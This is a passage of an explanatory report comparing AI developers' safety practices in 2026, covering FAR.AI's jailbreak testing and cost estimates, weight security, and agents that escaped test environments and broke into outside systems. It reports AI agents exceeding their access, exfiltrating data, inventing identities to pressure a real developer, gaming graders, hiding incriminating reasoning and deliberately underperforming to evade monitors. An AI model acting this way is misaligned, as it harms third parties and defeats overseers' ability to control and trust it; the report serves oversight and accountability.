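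This gap matters most in biology, where much of the skill lies in handling materials. Google cited the "disconnect between model evaluations and real-world risk" as a reason for the laboratory trial. Companies probably skip trials because recruiting and training volunteers takes longer than the few months between models. But if they keep relying on their last trial, their evidence about what a novice can do goes out of date as the models improve.

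An independent reviewer checks whether a company ran its internal tests properly and drew the right conclusions from them, whereas outside testers run their own tests. The institute found no such review of the flagship models at any of the nine companies. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, though the auditor will check whether the company followed its own framework.

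The institute also criticizes companies for neglecting the risks of internal use. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after the company's staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely. OpenAI told the institute that internal use becomes a risk in itself once a model is very good at hacking, because a model inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research might succeed. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, but by its own reasoning the outside tests came late. The institute writes that only OpenAI has disclosed this timing, which overlooks Meta's answer that its tests came first. Anthropic and Google didn't answer, so the evidence shows late testing only at OpenAI.

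One reviewer thought the companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and suspected them of "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences were marginal for the largest risks. Outsiders have directly measured the difference for one large risk, criminals getting a model's help with weapons or hacking.

### Four models under the same attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI attacked Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The researchers first built 360 harmful requests, 72 each on chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half of the requests seek technical details with little use except to do harm, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly state a harmful aim. The researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek's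 V4-Pro to write most of the requests.

They then collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from published research and online communities. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker on the team chose 500 more without tailoring them to any particular model.

The researchers tested each attack in up to three rounds against each model and domain. To advance, an attack had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers then tried it on all 72 requests in the domain and counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

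Another AI model judged whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful information. When people checked 600 answers, its verdicts matched theirs 89% of the time. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than reported.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
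|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

Attacks chosen by an expert did much better than random ones against models with weaker safeguards. On Grok, more than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Claude and GPT withstood every attack of both kinds, as did the companies' earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't depend on a single release.

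The researchers also put each of the 180 technical requests to the models ten times without a jailbreak. Grok gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the requests, Gemini and GPT to one each, and Claude to none.

The random attacks produced no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, even Grok and Gemini, which were weak in the other domains. One likely reason is filtering. With no attack applied, Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model generated anything, but none of the requests about hacking, explosives or nuclear material. Grok's blocked more than 80% of the biology requests and hardly any in those three domains. Claude's blocked every request in all five domains. Filtering can't be the full explanation, though, because GPT's service blocked almost none of the chemistry requests and GPT still resisted the attacks there, while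 Grok's blocked 39% of them and chemistry was among its weakest domains.

### The price of a jailbreak

To get the averages of $58 and $278, the researchers divided what they spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Multiplying each average by that number gives total spending of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 63 successes may be variations on a few ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what it would cost someone to work through the attacks in random order, try each on 8 requests, fully test the promising ones and stop at the first success. The expected cost is

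*C* = *c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (*N*/*W*) × *R*.

Here *c* is the average price of one request and *s* is the average chance that an attack passes the quick trial. A full test takes 103 requests, enough to tell with reasonable confidence an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The term in square brackets is the average number of requests spent on each attack. *N* is the number of attacks and *W* is the number expected to pass both the quick trial and the full test, so *N*/*W* is the number of attacks tried for each one expected to pass both. *R* raises the cost when the successful attacks closely resemble each other.

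The quick trial greatly reduces the attacker's costs. If 5% of attacks pass it, the attacker sends about 13 requests per attack instead of 103. The estimated cost is then $102 to $206 for Grok in each of the four domains where random attacks succeeded, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Without the trial, it would be $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

For Claude and GPT, *W* is zero, so the formula doesn't work. The researchers use 3 instead of zero, because when none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 would. This gives the figure of about $14,000, which is a lower limit that depends on how many attacks the researchers tried. The real price could be $15,000 or $15 million, or there could be no working attack to find.

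The hundredfold spread in FAR.AI's headline is the gap between Grok and this lower limit. On the simple average, Gemini is at least 50 times cheaper to break than Claude or GPT. By the more careful estimate, breaking Grok in a typical domain costs $164 and breaking Gemini costs $393, which shrinks the gaps to at least 87-fold and 36-fold. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also gives a price of only $24 for Grok in hacking, apparently from the simple average, yet hacking is the most expensive of Grok's four domains by the more careful estimate. The dollar figures are therefore rough, but the models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

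### How far to trust the result

The test leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and these are often more powerful. Claude's and GPT's clean records therefore show resistance to common attacks, but a skilled and persistent attacker may still get through. The cost estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so an amateur would need more time, though not necessarily more money.

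Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, and a jailbroken model might give wrong instructions that a criminal might not notice. Timm and colleagues doubt that errors could explain such a wide gap between the models, and they cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models noticeably worse. The specialists also disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives requests, which could have legitimate uses. This matters little for the comparison because the models identified nearly all the requests as harmful.

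The set-up could have favoured the stronger models, Claude and GPT. In the first round, they ran with medium reasoning and the other two models with high reasoning, so an attack that works only when Claude reasons at length could have been eliminated early. This probably didn't affect the overall result, since 500 expert attacks also failed. Because all 360 requests were harmful, the test can't measure how often Claude's strict filters turn away legitimate chemists or security researchers, which is one drawback of its robustness.

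According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI attacked GPT-5 to find weaknesses, and both OpenAI and Google made fixes after it reported problems. FAR.AI also sent the companies the full leaderboard report before publication so they could correct errors. The published version records no reply from xAI or Google.

The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, describes cells of the terrorist group Boko Haram training one another to jailbreak AI models.

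### A minimal standard

A model meets FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards if no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably get it to give practical help with weapons of mass destruction, explosives or hacking. FAR.AI recommends several layers of defence, so that one catches what another misses. A developer can filter inputs and outputs, monitor the model's reasoning before it answers, and check its internal activity for signs of a harmful response. It should also train the model not to let users override its safety rules, and test combinations of attacks.

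Of the four current flagship models in FAR.AI's test, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all the attacks. The standard requires only defences already in use, so it can show that Google and xAI are behind, but not whether Anthropic and OpenAI have done enough.

Meeting the standard takes time. Anthropic introduced its classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July, a year before the test. xAI's progress between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 was uneven. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains they found about as many as before or more.

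### Good tests, weak safeguards

The index's panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, and gave xAI a D-. The FAR.AI results have the same overall order of companies but put Google much closer to xAI. On a logarithmic scale from Grok's average price to the lower limit for Claude, Gemini is a little over a quarter of the way up, and would be lower if Claude's true price is above that limit. On the equivalent scale from xAI to Anthropic, the index puts Google 68% of the way up, AI Lab Watch 75%, and SaferAI 22%. SaferAI's figure is closest to the FAR.AI result, although SaferAI rated only Google's written promises.

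A difference between model generations doesn't explain this. The panel graded GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and FAR.AI attacked both. GPT-5.5 withstood everything.

Part of the explanation is that the risk assessment grade covers how well a company looks for danger, not how well it protects a model once it finds some. The companies' own conclusions about their models may also have played a part. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.5 as High in biology and hacking, which under its framework requires strong safeguards before release. Google had concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of the corresponding levels, so its own rules gave it less reason to invest in defences. If so, a company can test thoroughly and still release a poorly protected model, because it sets the threshold and interprets the results itself.

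A high score on a public benchmark does not show that a model's safeguards will hold. HarmBench measures how well a model resists attempts to make it misbehave, with 1 as the best score. In November 2025, Grok 4 scored 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.65, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). By May 2026, Grok 4.3 had reached 0.91 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.87, compared with 0.94 for Claude Opus 4.7. But FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in both Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers tend to patch widely known attacks, so a model can do well on a public benchmark while new combinations of the same ideas still work.

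The institute also collected results from a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, where lower scores are better. GPT-5.5 scored 41.5, Opus 4.7 scored 44.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68 and Grok 4.3 scored 90.1. But Gemini did much worse than Grok on expert virology questions that specialists think a model should refuse, scoring 99.5 against 43.9, where lower is also better. Gemini's biology filters apparently stop recognizable weapons requests but let through questions that could come from an ordinary virologist.

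Google also had trouble with safeguards before Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*, Gemini 3 Pro led nearly all general capability benchmarks at release but trailed other frontier models on safety. Google was among the companies that made fixes after FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved as a result. But FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that the improvement did not carry over to the more capable Gemini 3 Pro, which almost never refused such requests, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the persuasion less than 10% of the time.

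## Security of models and containment of agents

FAR.AI attacked the four models through the companies' own services, as an ordinary customer would. The safeguards it tested don't protect against theft of the weights, and they don't reliably stop a model from misbehaving while the company's staff are testing it. SaferAI's researchers treat these two dangers together in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, where "containment measures" means security controls that keep thieves from taking a model and keep a model from copying itself out.

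In 2026 a related failure turned out to be common. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, got into outsiders' computer systems during their developers' tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all acknowledged such cases.

### Promised protection for model weights

In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published a widely used scale for the security of model weights. Each of its five levels names the attackers that a company's defences should usually stop.

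| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable hacking organisations, mostly states, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The same organisations in their highest-priority operations |

Google DeepMind uses this scale in its framework. The September 2025 version recommends level 2 for a model that crosses the company's thresholds for weapons or hacking, level 3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate it. Anthropic designed its own ASL-3 tier, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, which is close to RAND's level 3. Anthropic therefore promised noticeably stronger protection than Google did for a model that could help people make biological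 weapons. But about a week before ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic revised its policy to exclude the most sophisticated insiders from the attackers the tier must stop. OpenAI's framework lists the controls needed for a model rated High without tying them to RAND's levels. xAI doesn't describe its controls but says they can prevent theft by a motivated non-state attacker, which is roughly level 2 or 3.

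In 2025, three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, adopted stronger protections as a precaution, including better security, because their tests could not rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). The companies reported these steps themselves, but they disclose far less about whether the new defences would work against the attackers they are meant to stop.

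AI companies appear to disclose little about how they protect model weights. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to invest in protecting unreleased weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores each company on what it has publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. Weight security had the lowest average score, 22.9%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 66.7% each, and the other thirteen averaged about 13%. By comparison, the eight companies whose models produce sound or images averaged 83.9% for helping people recognise AI-generated content.

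The researchers acknowledge that companies can have good reason to keep quiet about security, but that reason doesn't apply to the commitment to encourage outsiders to report flaws, on which companies averaged 34.4%. The researchers found this low score surprising because a company that pays for such reports benefits from advertising that it does.

### Insiders at OpenAI

OpenAI shared the top score for weight security in that study, but some of its staff thought its internal security was poor. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had raised concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Anyone with access to the company's code could read the technical details of many projects, and the employees feared that foreign governments could obtain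 them fairly easily. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. The shared code store holds no model weights, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. If so, the complaints concern know-how, which would help a rival build a similar model but wouldn't give it a finished one. In August, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, which suggests that OpenAI had come to agree with the employees.

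In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and OpenAI dismissed him. Prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in a conference room (Associated Press, *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). According to a court filing, Alfozan was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. Prosecutors have yet to prove their case. If they do, Alfozan would be the kind of insider that RAND's level 3 deals with, and better firewalls don't stop insiders.

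None of this involved stolen weights or shows that OpenAI's rivals are better protected. The Hugging Face attack drew reporters to OpenAI's security, and a company that attracts less attention can keep its internal disputes private.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that separated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

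Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators think the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The damage was modest, since the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July, suspecting an AI agent. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials they had used and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI went public on 21 July, eight days after the activity ended. According to updates to its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026), it then hired the security firm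 CrowdStrike to check its findings and had the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI also said it would isolate its test environments better, restrict internet access, tighten control over model weights and monitor more.

OpenAI admits in its technical report that, before the attack, it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Months earlier, two employees had written to top executives about the security of the tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times investigation. OpenAI's response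 to these warnings is stronger evidence of carelessness than the attack itself, since a careful company could also have had such an incident through bad luck.

OpenAI then found more cases and published six in September under a new reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*; Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it published four more, all from June, and rated two of them critical. In one, a model looking for public information got into an organisation's internal system, kept its access after its changes had been undone, and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data without telling its evaluators. In the other, a model took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* gives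 these details and counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's page by October, most of them from May and June.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company had published 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. Bonta also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent left its test environment. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours until people stepped in.

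### Incidents at the other leading developers

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during hacking tests. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reported this alongside OpenAI's case. Anadolu Agency dated the earliest Anthropic break-in to April, and Reuters reported a fourth case in September. Most of the other facts below come from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

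| Developer | What the agents did | When | Made public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 16 and 21 July | Hugging Face detected it |
| OpenAI | Entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister announced it |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic reviewed over 141,000 test runs |
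| Anthropic | Sent a false tip about a murder to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic reported it |
| Meta | Broke into one company | Not stated | 5 August | Meta reported it |
| Google | Broke into three companies | May | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal asked |

The companies were mostly better at publishing incidents than at noticing them. The Medicare case became public more than three months after it happened, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held only aggregate figures on health spending, and the government found that the agent had seen no personal information. The four cases that OpenAI published in October all dated from June, but the company learned of three of them only in August or September. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) makes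 the same point about the two critical cases. For much of that time, OpenAI couldn't have disclosed the cases because it didn't know about them.

Google's case looks worse, since three break-ins came to light only after at least 110 days and a newspaper's question. Anthropic searched its old test logs and reported what it found, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The timing suggests the Hugging Face attack prompted the search, but Anthropic still looked before anyone accused it. After the Philadelphia case, in which the police site had marked the tip as spam, Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also commissioned an outside organisation to examine how its models behave.

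The incidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic were less independent than they appear in the table. Irregular, a security startup that also tests models for OpenAI, ran the tests in which all three companies' models broke into outside systems. Its spokesperson traced the Meta case to the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. One contractor's mistake could therefore cause incidents at several developers, and choosing the most careful of those developers would not have prevented it. However, the companies chose the contractor and could have checked its work.

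The AI Safety Index can also miss incidents that aren't public. The break-ins at Google and the earliest one at Anthropic happened before its 3 June cut-off for evidence, but the panel couldn't consider them because nobody outside the companies and their contractor knew about them.

### Tests by the UK government

Government testers can run models themselves, so they don't have to rely on what each company notices and admits. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. That is about 8%, though with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%.

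Government testers can also lose control of a test. In October, Anthropic published the results of a review of a test that an institute ran in the summer. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model was supposed to break into a simulated network to retrieve some data. When its first attempts failed, it invented identities to press a real software developer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model it was dealing with real people. The company said its newer models are less likely to do this.

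The institute's most useful result for comparing developers covers only OpenAI's models. In September it reported on GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release in a fully simulated environment with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

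The rate therefore more than quadrupled from one OpenAI model to the next, while the company, its leaders and its safety framework stayed largely the same. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because the rate counts only completed attacks and a weaker model might try just as often and fail. Either way, a developer's name is a poor guide to how its next model will behave. The difference between two developers on this test would have to be more than fourfold to exceed the difference between these two OpenAI models.

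### What incident counts can show

The four developers in the table are also the four with the highest grades in the AI Safety Index. The Associated Press lists no incident at xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. This pattern has a simpler explanation than a link between good ratings and bad behaviour.

Suppose a company makes *n* test runs, each with a chance *p* of leading to a break-in. The company detects a share *d* of the break-ins and makes public a share *r* of those it detects. The number of incidents that outsiders can expect to hear about is

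*I* = *n* × *p* × *d* × *r*.

Only *p*, the chance of a break-in per run, measures how well the company contains its agents. In a hypothetical example, company A makes 500,000 runs with a 0.002% chance of a break-in each. It has ten break-ins, detects eight and publishes all eight. Company B makes 50,000 runs with a 0.01% chance each. It has five break-ins, detects two and publishes one. Company A appears worse because it published eight times as many break-ins, although its chance of a break-in per run is five times lower.

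Real companies differ on every term in the formula. The leaders probably run more tests, which raises *n*, and their more capable agents may raise *p*. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that Anthropic and other companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At that scale, even a small percentage of bad behaviour can add up to tens of thousands of episodes, the number that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining in September. Some of the testing aimed to provoke models into misbehaving, and most of the episodes aren't known to have caused real-world harm.

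Anthropic is unusual in having published the number of runs as well as the number of break-ins. Three break-ins in about 141,000 runs is roughly one in 47,000. This rate doesn't estimate how often a Claude agent would break out if given the chance, because many of the runs may have given it no opportunity. In tests of Opus 5.5 where the task could not be solved without escaping, the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. The two rates differ by a factor of about 700 within one company, so comparing companies would mean little unless their tests were nearly identical.

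Disclosure is also mostly voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observes that nobody had yet put AI incident reporting into wide practice. A company that reviews its logs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never checks, at least until outsiders find the second company's incidents. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found attempted attacks on the US Education Department's civil rights office and on Canada's national library and archives. It said the attempts on the American site appeared to come from OpenAI's agents and those in Canada were consistent with them, though it could not confidently attribute them. Outside detection makes the record a little fairer, but it works best against developers whose agents leave recognisable traces on public websites.

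The lack of reported incidents at xAI or DeepSeek is therefore almost no evidence that they are safe. It also doesn't show that they have had more incidents than the leading developers and covered them up, since their agents may be too weak to break into anything.

Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit blames one company for a problem that all the major developers have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta has the better evidence on how OpenAI handled its tests, because the company had warnings and went ahead. OpenAI has a point about the underlying behaviour, which appeared at four companies within a few months.

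The way companies train agents may be a common cause. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the chair of the International AI Safety Report, suggested in September that automatic graders had rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating that the graders could not see. In the hospital data case, an AI grader marked some of the model's answers as correct and others as wrong, without consistently flagging that the model had obtained the data improperly. Any developer that trains agents by rewarding finished tasks could make the same mistake. A careful developer would be more likely to catch it, but would still need a way to detect cheating that its graders miss.

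After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigators to establish which models took part, what safeguards were active and whether agents deceived people or worked together, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fix would remove the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. If investigators did this at several companies, they could separate failures caused by one developer's haste from those caused by methods they all use.

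## Release decisions: staged access, delays and open weights

A company whose model can break into other people's systems has to decide who can use it and when. In 2025, companies usually released their strongest models to the public or to paying subscribers on the day they announced them, and critics mostly complained that the safety reports came late. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each temporarily withheld a flagship model from most customers, and OpenAI cancelled another shortly before its planned launch. The companies chose some of these limits themselves, and the US government imposed the rest.

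| Model | First access | Published at release | Safeguards | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | Subscribers and developers, as an "experimental" version | No model card | Trained refusals and filters | Card three weeks later |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | Paying subscribers | No model card | Not described at release | Card six weeks later; Grok 4.1 had one at release |
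| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Selected organisations | System card | Restricted access | Mythos 5 succeeded it in June, also restricted |
| Muse Spark (Meta, April 2026) | The public, through Meta's own products | Risk tests, by June | Protections that Meta thought cut weapons risk from high to moderate | Muse Spark 1.1 in July |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 9 June 2026) | The public | System card | Blocks on help with hacking and weapons | Offline from 12 June to 1 July after a US order |
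| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, 26 June 2026) | Customers approved by the US government | METR's findings on cheating, soon after | Refusals, plus classifiers that read the model's internal activity | Public on 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 3 September 2026) | Customers generally; advanced hacking work for testers only | System card | Stricter refusals; monitoring that can stop the model | GPT-6 Cyber in November |
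| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, 30 September 2026) | Vetted security partners, testers and government | Model card, by 13 October | Vetting of organisations | Paying users on 13 October |
| Open-weight models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral | Anyone, by download | Performance results, but no tests for dangerous abilities | Trained refusals, which users can remove | New versions only; nobody can recall the old ones |

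### Late and missing reports

A model card, which some companies call a system card, is the developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one on 25 March 2025 and published a short card on 16 April. It had labelled the March version experimental, but any subscriber could use it. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its card on 20 August, after safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly criticized the omission. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025, saying the model wasn't at the frontier.

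OpenAI's excuse is the best of these because outsiders can check it against benchmarks. If a model is no more capable than ones the company has already tested, a new report would add little. xAI couldn't have used that excuse because it was advertising Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world. When a card comes late, outsiders can't object to the evidence until people are already using the model.

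xAI published its Grok 4.1 card on time in November 2025, but the card's tests for weapons and hacking were all public benchmarks. Punctuality is much easier to fix than the quality of the testing.

### Access in steps

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws. The Future of Life Institute writes that it found thousands of previously unknown flaws, in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50.

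Attackers and defenders can use this ability equally well, so it matters a great deal who gets it first. If the people who maintain browsers and operating systems get the model a few months before everyone else, they can repair many of the flaws before criminals can look for them. Their head start ends when the public gets the same ability or another developer releases an equally good model without restrictions.

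With its next models, Anthropic made general abilities widely available but restricted hacking abilities. Anyone could use Fable 5, while only trusted organisations could use Mythos, which the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* (July 2026) describes as Fable 5 without the safeguards.

OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical for hacking, the top level in its framework. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that during testing the model found two unknown flaws in a browser engine and used them in an attack. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring are meant to catch some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI warned customers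 that these checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

OpenAI's evidence that Astra was better behaved than Sol looks weaker next to a government test. OpenAI planted decoy targets around the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results may be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. A company that saw only the first result would have been too confident.

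On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI noted that Astra broke safety rules unprompted less often than Sol did. That is a reasonable ground for releasing Astra, but it becomes less reassuring if later models are even harder to monitor.

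Google followed at the end of September, saying it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The first users included security organisations that Google had vetted under its Fairwind programme, which forbids them to share or resell their access (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*).

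Thirteen days later Google opened Argon to paying developers, businesses and subscribers. The page title of its announcement was "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), but users of the free service still couldn't get it (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*). Unlike vetting an organisation, charging a subscription fee is mostly not a safety measure, although a payment record does make a user slightly easier to trace.

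### Restrictions from the US government

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for officials to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026) also reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that officials were still working out the details when they first stepped in.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American citizens, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety, the reported cause was a jailbreak discovered by Amazon that got Fable 5 to search for software flaws. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave no more help than other public models would.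 The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic worked with officials to build a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Mythos 5, the version without the safeguards, came back sooner, on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic supply it to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies. Officials apparently had more confidence in limiting who could use the model than in filters.

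OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol the same day and, at the government's request, limited it to customers the administration had approved, though it said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The public release came on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Formally, OpenAI agreed to a request while Anthropic obeyed an order, but the difference is probably smaller in practice because OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products overnight.

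Neither episode is evidence of a company's own caution, and the effects of government pressure can later be mistaken for such caution. No attack succeeded against Fable 5 in FAR.AI's tests that summer, and the detection system that Anthropic built to get the model back may have contributed to that result. The system can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 resisted the attacks too.

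The restrictions also applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers whose safeguards FAR.AI found strongest. Officials were worried about the models that were best at hacking, and those two companies had made them. xAI's Grok 4.5 was far easier to jailbreak, but it was not among the best at hacking.

### Pauses and a shelved model

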